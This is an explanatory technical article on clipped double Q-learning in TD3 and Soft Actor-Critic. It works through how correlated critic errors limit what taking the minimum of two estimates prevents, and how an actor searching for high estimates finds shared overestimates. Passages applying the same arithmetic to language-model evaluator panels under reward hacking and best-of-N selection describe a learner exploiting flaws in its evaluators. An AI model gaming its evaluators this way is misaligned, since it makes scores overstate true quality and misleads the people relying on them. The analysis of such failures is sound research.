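# Correlated errors in twin critics and what taking the minimum can and cannot prevent

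## Why actor-critic systems take the lower of two estimates

Clipped double Q-learning is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A system that uses it trains two neural networks to predict how much reward an action will bring, and learns from the lower prediction. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced it in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* as part of the TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient) algorithm. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) incorporated it the same year, and Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) still count SAC among the most widely adopted algorithms in the field in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*.

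Taking the lower of the two estimates protects against overestimation, but only where the critics differ. Both critics usually learn from the same data and towards the same targets, so they can overestimate together. The more similar their errors are, the less protection the minimum gives.

### A pendulum, an actor and a critic

In one example task, a motor has to keep a pendulum upright. The state s is the pendulum's angle and speed, the action a is the motor's torque, and the reward r is 1 for every time step the pendulum stays up. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting a little less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a pendulum that never falls has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

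Torque varies continuously, so the system cannot list every action and compare them. A neural network called the actor takes the state as input and outputs a torque. Another network, the critic, computes Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and letting the actor choose every later action. The actor learns by adjusting its weights to raise the critic's estimate, so the update can favor an action either because it is good or because the critic overrates it.

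To train the critic, the system stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state s′) in a replay buffer, draws batches from it, and moves Q(s, a) towards a learning target:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the actor's choice in s′.

The target y is partly an estimate. In practice it is computed with slowly updated copies of the networks, called target networks, which keep it from jumping around. Suppose the pendulum is upright and the true value of the next step is 100, but the critic's estimate is 110. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 110 = 109.9, when it should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Nearly all of the error has moved back one time step, and further updates can carry it further back. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, contrasts this with supervised learning, where the targets are observed data and errors do not compound in this way.

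### How choosing the highest estimate turns noise into bias

Errors that travel backwards do more harm because they don't average out. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) showed why in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied Q-learning, an older method for choosing from a short list of actions. Its target uses the highest estimate in the next state: y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

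Say the motor has five possible torques, all equally good, and each estimate carries an independent random error spread evenly between −ε and +ε. Every single estimate is right on average. The highest of the five is not, because it is usually one with a large positive error. For n equally good actions the expected excess in the target is

γ ε (n − 1)/(n + 1).

Ignoring the discount, the expected overestimate is a third of ε with two actions and two thirds of ε with five, and it approaches ε as the number of actions grows. It is zero if one action is so much better than the rest that no error could change the ranking.

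The excess then accumulates over the steps of a path. If each step contributes c before discounting, the total is γc + γ²c + γ³c + ..., which approaches 99c on a long path when γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, since it requires equally good actions at every step, but it implies very small tolerances. For a path of 60 steps to a goal worth 1, with five actions at each step, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that learning should fail once ε exceeds 0.00943. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle, using six kinds of function approximator. One of the weaker approximators often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no true value in the task could exceed 1.

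Their formula assumes that the errors for different actions are independent, though they note in a footnote that this is generally untrue in function approximation. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) removed the assumption in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. If m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates average zero across the actions but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). This bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, and whatever their source.

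According to the same paper, an error that raises every value by the same amount does not change the ranking of actions, so the resulting policy need not be any worse. The damage comes from uneven errors, because learning targets spread wrong information about which states are better than others.

### From Double Q-learning to the minimum

The first remedy was to choose with one estimator and evaluate with another. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, keeps two tables of values, A and B. For each new experience a random draw decides which table to update. If it is A's turn, the system looks up the action a* that table A rates highest in the next state, but takes the value of that action from table B:

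y = r + γ Q_B(s′, a*).

Table B was not updated with the lucky run that inflated a* in table A, so B's estimate of a* is not inflated by the choice. The method depends on this, and van Hasselt stresses that the tables must learn from separate sets of experience. The method can still underestimate the value of the best action, because table A will sometimes pick a worse one, and a fair estimate of that action's value is lower.

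The roulette example in "Double Q-learning" shows how large the overestimation can be. A one-dollar bet loses about five cents on average, and the player can walk away for $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with one standard learning-rate schedule valued every kind of bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The overestimation was almost the same for every bet, so it barely affected how the bets compared with each other, but it made betting look better than leaving. Double Q-learning converged much faster and showed no significant underestimation in this example.

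An actor-critic system does not take an explicit maximum over a list of actions, so it was less obvious that it would suffer from the same bias. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that it does, under mild conditions. Their proof compares two small updates of the actor, one that follows the slope of the critic's estimate and one that follows the slope of the true value. The critic's estimate is at least as high after the first update as after the second, while the true value is no higher. So if the critic's estimate is not too low on average after the second update, it must be too high, or at best exactly right, after the first.

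They then tried the existing remedies. Double DQN, from the 2015 paper, uses a network and its slowly updated copy as the two estimators. In an actor-critic system, the actor changes so gradually that the two were nearly the same, and the bias hardly changed. A closer adaptation of Double Q-learning used two actors and two critics, with each critic learning from the other's estimates. This worked better but still left some overestimation. Their paper attributes this to the critics being "not entirely independent", since each one appears in the other's learning target and both learn from the same replay buffer. As a result, in some states the second critic rates the first actor's action even higher than the first critic does, when the first critic's estimate is generally already too high.

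Their fix was to stop the second estimate from ever raising the target above the first:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

To save computation, TD3 keeps only one actor and trains both critics on this same target y. Twin critics also learn from the same batches, whereas Double Q-learning (2010) gave its two estimators separate experience and separate targets. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) describes SAC's pair as "structured identically and trained in the same way but initialized differently". Twin critics therefore lose most of the independence that Double Q-learning relied on, and they use the minimum to limit overestimation instead.

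### What the rule guarantees

According to the 2018 paper, a target that uses the minimum "cannot introduce any additional overestimation over using the standard Q-learning target", because the lower of two estimates is never above the first. This holds however correlated the two critics' errors are, but it only bounds the target relative to one critic's estimate, so the target can still exceed the true value.

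In the pendulum example, the true value of the next step is 100, so the correct target is also 100. The first critic's estimate is 110 throughout, which on its own would give a target of 109.9.

| Q₁ | Q₂ | Target if Q₂ evaluates (Double Q-learning) | Target with the minimum | Error with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 97 | 97.03 | 97.03 | −2.97 |
| 110 | 104 | 103.96 | 103.96 | +3.96 |
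| 110 | 110 | 109.90 | 109.90 | +9.90 |
| 110 | 125 | 124.75 | 109.90 | +9.90 |

Every row satisfies the guarantee. The last row is the case the rule was designed for, where the second critic would have made things worse. But in three of the four rows the target is still too high, because both critics overestimate. The critics add an error of γ min(e₁, e₂) to the target, where e₁ and e₂ are their individual errors, so when both are positive, taking the minimum selects the smaller overestimate but doesn't remove it.

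The guarantee also covers only a single target, computed from the two current critics. The inequality does not compare whole training runs, because a system trained from the start with one critic would have learned a different Q₁.

A stronger theorem in the paper's supplement does concern the true values. If the states and actions are finite, the values are stored in a table, every state-action pair is visited infinitely often, and the learning rates are suitable, then both estimates converge to the optimal values. Part of the proof shows that the two tables become identical. Both move towards the same y, so a learning rate of 0.1 removes a tenth of their gap at every update. Losing the gap is harmless here because both tables also converge to the right values. Neural networks trained on limited data have no such guarantee, and for them a small gap may just mean that taking the minimum can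 correct little.

Fujimoto and colleagues accepted that taking the lower estimate can make values too low, by an amount that depends on the size and correlation of the errors. They considered this far preferable to overestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions, so the error does not spread through the policy as it does when an action is overrated.

The practical reason for taking the minimum is that it often raises scores a lot. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, TD3 averaged a return of 4,185 over ten runs, compared with 850 without the minimum and 2,446 for the version with two actors and ordinary Double Q-learning. Removing the minimum also lowered returns on two other simulated walkers, Hopper (from 3,305 to 1,837) and Walker2d (from 4,565 to 2,579), but raised them slightly on HalfCheetah, from 9,533 to 9,793. Returns alone don't show how much error the two critics still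 shared.

### Which estimate the actor climbs

TD3 trains the actor to maximize only the first critic's estimate, Q₁, and uses the minimum of the two critics only in the learning target. Suppose Q₁ overestimates the value of some torque and Q₂ does not. Taking the minimum keeps that error out of the targets for earlier states, but the actor still moves towards the overestimated torque until training on that torque, or on similar ones, lowers Q₁'s estimate.

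TD3 also guards against overestimation with target policy smoothing, which adds a little clipped random noise to the next action before the critics evaluate it. Over many updates, the target averages the estimates for nearby actions. This lowers a narrow peak in the estimates, but a peak much broader than the noise remains because the nearby actions are overestimated too.

SAC uses the minimum in both places. Its actor is random by design: it outputs a probability distribution π over actions, and training rewards it for keeping that distribution spread out. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, put the lower estimate into the learning target and also into the gradient that updates the actor, which therefore seeks actions with a high value of

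min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)) − α log π(a | s),

where α sets how much the randomness is worth. They found that SAC could learn even a 21-dimensional humanoid task with a single critic, but that two critics sped up training significantly, especially on harder tasks. They describe the critics as trained "independently". That refers to the separate parameter updates, since the same minimum enters the target for both.

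TD3 trains its actor on Q₁ alone, so the actor can learn to choose an action that only Q₁ overrates. SAC trains its actor on the minimum of the two estimates, so a lower estimate from Q₂ prevents this. SAC's actor can still learn to choose a bad action if both critics overrate it, because its updates favor actions with a high minimum, and a shared overestimate raises that minimum.

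## What the minimum does to correlated errors at a single action

At any one state and action, the critics' errors are just two numbers, e₁ and e₂. Each is the sum of a shared error c and a separate error u:

e₁ = c + u₁ and e₂ = c + u₂.

Since c appears in both, it has no influence on which error is lower, and

min(e₁, e₂) = c + min(u₁, u₂).

Taking the minimum of the two estimates doesn't remove any of their shared error. In the pendulum example, the estimates of 110 and 104 have errors of +10 and +4, which could be a shared error of +7 with separate errors of +3 and −3. The minimum then has an error of 7 − 3 = +4. If both estimates rise by another 20, the minimum's error also rises by 20, to +24.

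Other splits work too. A shared error of +4 with separate errors of +6 and 0 leads to the same minimum. But if c is the average of the two errors, the separate errors are equal and opposite, and the minimum becomes something a program can compute without knowing the true value:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this identity to describe clipped double Q-learning as the average of the two critics' estimates minus a penalty of half their disagreement. Both the true value and the shared error cancel out of Q₁ − Q₂, so only the separate errors affect the penalty. If the critics agree, the penalty is zero, even if both are 50 too high. Adding critics doesn't remove the shared error. With ten, the minimum's error is still c plus the lowest of the ten separate errors.

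### How much the minimum subtracts on average

To say how large the penalty usually is, we need an assumption about how the errors vary. Suppose they follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, in which each error has average μ and standard deviation σ, and the correlation between them is ρ. The gap e₁ − e₂ then has average zero and variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). A Gaussian variable with average zero and standard deviation s has an average absolute value of s√(2/π), so the average disagreement is 2σ√((1 − ρ)/π). The minimum subtracts half of that:

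E[min(e₁, e₂)] = μ − σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derived this result for clipped double Q-learning. It is a special case of an older formula from statistics, which Nadarajah and Kotz (2008) set out for circuit designers in *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables*. The general version allows different averages μ₁ and μ₂ and different standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. With θ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂), it is

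E[min(e₁, e₂)] = μ₁Φ((μ₂ − μ₁)/θ) + μ₂Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/θ) − θφ((μ₁ − μ₂)/θ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density.

The table applies the simpler formula to two critics that each overestimate by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The last column gives the probability that both errors are positive, in which case the minimum is too high.

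| Error correlation ρ | Average error of the minimum | Probability that the minimum is too high |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −3.9 | 31% |
| 0 | −2.6 | 38% |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 46% |
| 0.9 | +1.2 | 55% |
| 0.99 | +2.4 | 60% |
| 1 | +3.0 | 62% |

On average, the minimum underestimates when ρ is below about 0.72, and some overestimation remains when ρ is higher. But even with unrelated errors, where the minimum is 2.6 too low on average, both critics overestimate 38% of the time, so the minimum does too.

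Earlier analyses could not produce a table like this because they fixed both μ and ρ at zero. In *Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, He and Hou (2020) assumed independent Gaussian errors with zero mean and proved that the expected minimum is −σ/√π, or about −0.56σ. For two critics with errors spread evenly between −δ and +δ, their formula gives −δ/3, or about −0.58σ, so the minimum underestimates on average in both cases and the shape of the distribution matters little.

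Saglam and colleagues reject both assumptions. They argue that errors averaging zero would contradict the bias that the minimum is meant to correct, and that critics sharing a replay buffer and learning targets cannot have independent errors. The second objection is clearly right. The first needs a qualification, because errors can average zero over all actions and still be positive on average at the action the actor chooses, as in Thrun and Schwartz's example. But the learning target uses the chosen action, so a positive μ is the more realistic assumption for that target.

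Their own result also simplifies by treating μ₁ and μ₂ as equal, although they first argue that μ₁ should be at least as large because the actor trains on the first critic. Cicek, Duran and colleagues (2021) make the same approximation in *AWD3*, arguing that both critics learn from the same data and targets. If the averages do differ, the minimum removes more. With averages of 6 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, the general formula gives −0.2 instead of +1.2. The correlation ρ is 0.9 in both cases because constant offsets don't affect it.

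### Why ρ alone does not determine the reduction

The correlation enters the formula only through σ√(1 − ρ). If the shared error c and the two separate errors are all independent of one another, this quantity equals the standard deviation of the separate errors, σᵤ, so the average reduction is σᵤ/√π and does not depend on the spread of the shared error.

If the separate errors have a standard deviation of 5, the minimum subtracts 2.8 on average. When the shared error does not vary, ρ is 0. When the shared error has a standard deviation of 50, ρ is 0.99 and the minimum still subtracts 2.8 on average, but the critics' total errors are about ten times as large.

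This also limits a side benefit that Fujimoto and colleagues claimed for the rule. They pointed out that the expected minimum falls as the variance of the errors grows, so the target favors states whose values the critics estimate more precisely. That holds for independent errors, but if the errors are highly correlated, the penalty can be small even when the critics are very uncertain. An action with an error spread of 10 and ρ = 0.99 gets the same average penalty, 0.56, as an action with an error spread of 1 and ρ = 0.

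### Three meanings of "correlated errors"

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and the formula gives different answers depending on which one they put into it.

One is a shared average bias, where both critics overestimate by about 8 everywhere. This belongs in the mean error μ and is not strictly correlation, because computing a correlation first subtracts the averages.

Errors can also be correlated across actions for one trained pair of critics. With the weights fixed after training, this means that Q₁ and Q₂ tend to overrate the same torques.

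The last is correlation across training runs, where the state and action stay fixed and the randomness comes from training the pair of critics repeatedly. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, use averages and variances of this kind, taken over the random starting weights, which are the only difference between their ensemble members. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* likewise assumes independent Gaussian predictions for a given input, and justifies this by citing the many sources of randomness that affect training.

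The correlation between the critics' errors across runs depends on what changes between runs. In one example, half of all possible datasets lead both critics to overrate a torque by 10, the other half lead both to underrate it by 10, and the critics' separate errors are small. If every run collects a new dataset, the average bias is zero and the correlation is close to 1. If every run instead uses the same dataset, one that causes overrating, and trains the two critics separately from new starting weights, the average bias is +10 and the correlation is zero. The critics are no better in the second case. The shared error has moved from ρ to μ, and the minimum fails to remove it either way. So critics can be "independent given the data" and still share a large error that the data cause.

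An actor trains against one pair of critics, not an average over possible runs, and it compares actions within a state. An offset that is the same for every torque does not change their ranking, as van Hasselt and colleagues noted, and it adds nothing to the gradient the actor follows. So the correlation that matters for choosing an action is whether the two critics' errors rise and fall together across the actions available in the same state.

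Pooling all states can give a very different figure. This example has two states, each with three equally good torques.

| State and torque | Error of Q₁ | Error of Q₂ | Error of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | +22 | +18 | +18 |
| A, none | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| A, right | +18 | +22 | +18 |
| B, left | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| B, none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, right | −2 | +2 | −2 |

Within each state, the two critics' errors have a correlation of −1, so the second critic helps much more than one would expect from the correlation of 0.95 over all six rows. With Q₁ alone, left is 4 points above right in both states. Taking the minimum removes that false preference completely, but it puts the no-torque action 2 points above the other two.

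The statistical reason is the law of total covariance, which states that the pooled covariance equals the covariance between the two critics' state averages plus the average covariance within states. The first term can be much larger than the second. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a similar gap in the scores a language model gave to chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the best of four answers by the model's score captured 21% of the possible gain over a random choice, partly because the model gave so many tied scores. These correlations are between scores and a reference rather than between two sets of errors, but the arithmetic is the same, with prompts in place of states and answers in place of actions.

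A state-wide offset can still bias the actor's choice in the preceding state, because it enters the learning targets. If one torque there leads to state A in the table and another leads to state B, the target for the first will be almost 20 too high relative to the target for the second.

### Does the minimum need independent errors?

The formula shows that the minimum can work even when the two critics' errors are not independent. *Decorrelated Double Q-learning* (Chen, 2020) makes a weaker claim than requiring independence, namely that the critics should be "as independent as possible to mitigate overestimation bias".

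When the two critics' errors have equal averages and spreads, taking the minimum lowers the average estimate at any correlation below 1. The reduction shrinks gradually at first as the correlation rises from zero. Compared with independent errors, it is 71% as large at ρ = 0.5, 32% at ρ = 0.9 and 10% at ρ = 0.99. Negative correlation makes the reduction larger, by up to 41% at ρ = −1. If only the spreads differ, there is still a reduction at perfect correlation, averaging 2.0 for standard deviations of 10 and 5.

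Independence isn't sufficient either. In the condition that Saglam and colleagues derive, the minimum underestimates on average only if

σ > μ√(π/(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0, the minimum overestimates on average once the common bias μ exceeds 0.56σ. For critics with σ = 10 and a common bias of 8, independent errors leave the minimum 2.4 too high on average. Even at ρ = −1 it is 0.02 too high, so with σ = 10, no correlation is low enough to remove the overestimate at this bias or a larger one.

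Nor is the largest reduction always the best one. With μ = 3 and σ = 10, independent critics make the minimum almost as wrong on average as a single critic, only in the other direction, and a correlation of 0.72 would give the right average. He and Hou regard this underestimation as harmful in its own right, and replace the minimum with a weighted mix of the minimum and the average. A weight β of 1 on the minimum is the usual rule, and 0 is the plain average. Cicek and colleagues worked out the weight that makes the expected error zero, which for equal spreads is

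β = (μ/σ)√(π/(1 − ρ)).

In the running example, the required weight is 0.53 at ρ = 0, so the ordinary minimum, which has a weight of 1, subtracts nearly twice as much as it should. The required weight rises to 1.7 at ρ = 0.9 and 5.3 at ρ = 0.99. Cicek and colleagues accordingly let the weight exceed 1, but only up to 2.5. Multiplying the penalty can correct the average error, but it can't identify which actions have a shared error, because the penalty contains no information about c.

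Twin critics can share a few severe errors even when the overall correlation between their errors is low. Suppose each critic has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, and both have an additional shared error of +50 on one action in a hundred. The overall correlation is only 0.20, and the minimum is 5.1 too low on average, but it is about 44 too high on the affected actions. An actor that searches for high estimates may choose these actions far more often than 1% of the time.

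### Why the critics' outputs cannot reveal a shared error

The parameters μ, σ and ρ in the formulas above describe the critics' errors. An error is the difference between a critic's output and the true value, which is not available to the system, so the shared error can't be estimated from the critics' outputs alone.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a paper about panels of language models that score other models' answers. Their argument carries over directly. Each output is the true value plus an error, Q₁ = q + e₁ and Q₂ = q + e₂. Take any function h of the state and action, add it to the true value, and subtract it from both errors:

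Q₁ = (q + h) + (e₁ − h) and Q₂ = (q + h) + (e₂ − h).

Every output and every disagreement is the same as before, but the shared error has changed by h. Afrin and Shihab define errors to average zero over the candidate answers for each prompt, so they require h to do the same. Without that convention, h can be anything.

Estimates of 110 and 104, for example, differ by 6 whether the true value is 100 (errors of +10 and +4), 107 (errors of +3 and −3) or 120 (errors of −10 and −16). Comparing the critics' outputs over many actions doesn't show whether their errors are correlated, because two accurate critics also produce highly correlated outputs by tracking the same true values.

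Separating these cases requires outside information or further assumptions. In reinforcement learning, the rewards provide outside information. The true value of an action must equal the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so an arbitrary h would conflict with the recorded transitions where they are plentiful. But if the replay buffer contains no example of a torque in some region of states, no recorded reward there can conflict with a shared overestimate of that torque's value.

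Trying the action and adding up the rewards that follow gives a direct but usually noisy reference. Subtracting the same reference from both critics' estimates puts the same noise into both measured errors, where it looks exactly like a shared error. If the true errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, and the reference has independent noise of the same size, the measured correlation is 0.5. Afrin and Shihab show that using two references with independent noise, one for each critic, keeps the noise from adding to the covariance between the measured errors.

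## What happens when an actor searches for the highest minimum

The averages and probabilities above apply to an action picked without regard to the critics' estimates. But an actor picks an action because its minimum estimate is high, and that minimum can be high because both critics overrate the action.

Suppose the pendulum's motor has N equally good torques, and the two critics' errors on each torque, e₁ and e₂, are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Since the true values are all the same, the torque with the highest minimum is the one with the highest min(e₁, e₂).

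### Searching N actions against two critics

A useful reference point is the level that an action's error has a 1 in N chance of exceeding. For a single critic with Gaussian errors and N = 100, this level is 2.33σ. The largest of 100 independent errors exceeds it about 63% of the time.

With two critics, the minimum exceeds a level t only if both errors do. Let p(t) be the probability that one critic's error exceeds t. If the two critics' errors are independent, the probability for the minimum is p(t)², so the level that one action in N exceeds satisfies

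p(t)² = 1/N, or p(t) = 1/√N.

With a single critic, one action in √N exceeds that level. Searching 10,000 actions for the highest minimum of two independent critics is therefore like searching 100 actions for the highest estimate from one critic. The levels below, in units of σ, and the other numbers derived from the model are new calculations, not measurements.

| Number of actions N | One critic | Minimum of two independent critics |
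|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 1.28 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 2.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 3.09 |

So independence slows exploitation but doesn't stop it. The actor has to search 100 million actions instead of 10,000 to find an error of 3.72σ, but a long enough search can find an error of any size.

### How fast the error grows when the critics are correlated

If the errors are correlated, an action that one critic overrates is more likely to fool the other as well. Zhou and Xiao (2015), in *Tail Asymptotics for the Extremes of Bivariate Gaussian Random Fields*, give a standard approximation for the probability that two correlated Gaussian errors both exceed a high level t, measured in units of σ:

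P(e₁ > t and e₂ > t) ≈ (1 + ρ)² / (2πt²√(1 − ρ²)) × exp(−t²/(1 + ρ)).

Setting this equal to 1/N and taking logarithms gives t²/(1 + ρ) plus some much smaller terms on one side, and log N on the other. For large N, the level therefore grows as

σ√((1 + ρ) log N).

The corresponding result for one critic is σ√(2 log N). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies how to select the best of N answers, gives √(2 log N) as an upper bound on the expected highest of N standard Gaussian values, with a gap that vanishes as N grows. The ratio of the error the actor can find with two critics to the error it can find with one therefore tends to √((1 + ρ)/2) as N grows. This limit is 0.71 for independent errors, 0.87 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.97 at ρ = 0.9.

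These limits are somewhat pessimistic for searches of a realistic size. *Conjunction probability of smooth centered Gaussian processes* (Pham, 2019) expresses the joint probability as an exact integral. Solving it numerically for a million actions gives ratios of 0.65, 0.81 and 0.94. The table shows the levels themselves and the number of actions that would give the same level with a single critic.

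| Error correlation ρ | Level for the minimum | Level for the average of the two critics | Actions against one critic that give the minimum's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.09 | 3.36 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.87 | 4.12 | about 19,000 |
| 0.9 | 4.49 | 4.63 | about 280,000 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 1,000,000 |

The last column extends the √N result. The "coefficient of tail dependence" describes how often two variables are extreme together, and for Gaussian variables it is (1 + ρ)/2, according to *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014). This implies that searching N actions against two critics is roughly like searching N^((1+ρ)/2) actions against one. The exponent is 1/2 for independent errors, 3/4 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.95 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.5, the power law alone gives 32,000 actions instead of 19,000, which is too high by almost a factor of two.

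Correlation limits how much adding critics can help. With J independent critics, searching N actions is like searching N^(1/J) actions against one critic, so with ten critics, searching a million actions is like searching about four. But if every pair of critics has an error correlation of ρ, then in the limit of a very long search, the error the actor finds can't fall below √ρ times what it would find with a single critic, however many critics there are. At ρ = 0.9 this limit is 0.95, hardly better than the 0.97 that two critics already achieve.

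### The minimum and the average under search

The average of two critics' errors is Gaussian, with variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The level that one action in N exceeds therefore grows as σ√((1 + ρ) log N), the same leading term as for the minimum. At a randomly chosen action, the minimum of two independent critics is 0.56σ below their average, but most of this advantage is gone at the levels a search reaches.

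A search for a high minimum favors actions on which the critics agree. *High Minima of Gaussian Processes* (Hashorva and Novikov, 2026) proves that when the minimum of several Gaussian variables is above a very high level t, the variables that matter for the minimum are only slightly above t. For two critics whose errors have equal standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, each error then exceeds t by about (1 + ρ)σ²/t on average. If the errors of two independent critics both exceed 3.09σ, their estimates differ by about 0.27σ on average, compared with 1.13σ at a random action, so the minimum is only about 0.13σ below their average. An actor that searches hard for a high minimum may therefore end up at an action where both critics are badly wrong and disagree less than usual.

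A second critic can be nearly useless if its errors vary more than the first's. By Hashorva and Novikov's result, the probability of a very high minimum depends mainly on the lowest-variance weighted average of the critics' errors, with no negative weights. If the errors have standard deviations of 5 and 10 and a correlation of 0.9, that average puts all its weight on the steadier critic. When the steadier critic greatly overrates an action, the noisier one typically overrates it by 1.8 times as much, so it rarely lowers the minimum.

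Afrin and Shihab reached the same growth law from another direction, for averages of language-model evaluators. A generator produces K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. The expected amount by which this score overstates the answer's quality is then at most

b + √(2v log K),

where b is the evaluators' average offset for the prompt and v bounds the spread of their averaged error. For two evaluators with Gaussian errors of equal spread, v = σ²(1 + ρ)/2, and the second term becomes σ√((1 + ρ) log K).

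This bound needs fewer assumptions than the model of equally good actions. The candidates may differ in quality, their errors may be related, and the errors need not be Gaussian as long as their tails are no heavier. The bound also covers the minimum, because at the action with the highest minimum, the minimum's error is no greater than the averaged error, which is no greater than the largest averaged error among all K actions.

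The paper also shows that the chosen candidate is worse than the best one by at most 2√(2v log K) on average. This bound does not carry over to the minimum with the same constant, because one critic's underestimate is enough to lower the minimum and make the actor miss a good action, whereas an average would reduce the effect of that error.

Both bounds can be far from tight. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, with the true qualities varying as much as the errors. The overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. They also had five real evaluators choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. The minimum picked a correct answer 10.8% of the time and the average 10.0%, too small a difference to say which is better. This evidence is thin because only 3% of the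 generated answers were correct, but it fits the prediction that the two rules perform similarly under search.

### Searching one critic or searching the minimum

The actor described so far searches for the highest minimum, as in SAC, whereas TD3's actor searches for the highest Q₁. Both designs are still in use, and the experiments in *DAMPER* (2026) include one of each.

When an actor maximizes Q₁, the second critic can act as a fresh check because the actor did not choose the action for its Q₂ estimate. An action that exploits an error in Q₁ inflates the learning target only if Q₂ overestimates it too. *Limit laws for random vectors with an extreme component* shows that when one of two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ reaches an extreme level b, the other centers on ρb, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²) times its usual one. The next table applies this to 10,000 actions, where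 the search finds an error of about 3.72σ in Q₁.

| Error correlation ρ | Average error of Q₂ at the action Q₁ rates highest | Probability that Q₂ overrates that action too | Error of the minimum if the actor searches the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.33σ |
| 0.5 | 1.86σ | 98% | 2.96σ |
| 0.9 | 3.35σ | over 99.9% | 3.48σ |

If the critics' errors are independent, Q₂'s estimate for an action chosen to maximize Q₁ is right on average, and the target is far more accurate than if the actor had searched the minimum. Double Q-learning relies on the same effect. But even at a moderate correlation of 0.5, Q₂ almost always overestimates the action's value too, and at 0.9 it shares most of Q₁'s error.

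Q₂'s estimate of the action's value can even exceed Q₁'s. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced the minimum to guard against this case, which occurs in this model 1.6% of the time at ρ = 0.5 and 20% of the time at ρ = 0.9.

Climbing Q₁ has an advantage in the target, but it can lead the actor to choose worse actions. If both critics rate some torque correctly, an actor that climbs Q₁ will still give it up for one that is truly worse by as much as 3.72σ, and the system will then apply the worse torque to the real pendulum. If the critics are independent, an actor that climbs the minimum will accept a loss of at most about 2.33σ. Which design is better depends on whether errors in the targets or errors in the actions do more damage, and the model can't be used to determine that. At high correlations the choice of design hardly matters, because both actors find nearly the same errors.

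### Where real actors depart from the model

Some actions are usually better than others, and a wider search finds more of them as well as more errors. The model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that all actions are equally good. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a robot policy proposes N actions at each step and executes the one that a learned critic rates highest. On four simulated tasks, success roughly increased with N. Average success peaked at 32, the largest number tried, but was only marginally higher than at 8 or 16. A search of this size evidently found more good actions than harmful errors. The model better describes cases where the remaining differences in true value are small compared with the errors.

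**Gradient ascent is a local search.** An actor changes its output in small steps that raise the estimate, rather than comparing N separate actions, so it can stop at a peak much lower than the highest one. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) shows a TD3 actor stuck this way on a pendulum task in which some ranges of torque are unsafe. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) also lists finding only locally optimal actions as a drawback of actors.

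An actor that misses the highest peak may also miss the worst shared error, which partly protects against exploitation. Jain and colleagues treat missing the peak as a defect, so they train several actors and use whichever proposal the critic rates highest. They prove that this leads to the optimal policy if the values are stored in a table and evaluated exactly. With an inaccurate critic, better search would also find more overrated actions.

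Other systems restrict the search on purpose. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) leaves a pretrained robot policy unchanged and steers its actions towards higher estimates, but subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the steering.

Taking the minimum also changes the surface the actor climbs. At each point, SAC's actor follows the slope of the lower critic. If the other critic slopes the opposite way, the climb stops where the two estimates cross, which can keep the actor from reaching a false peak in one critic.

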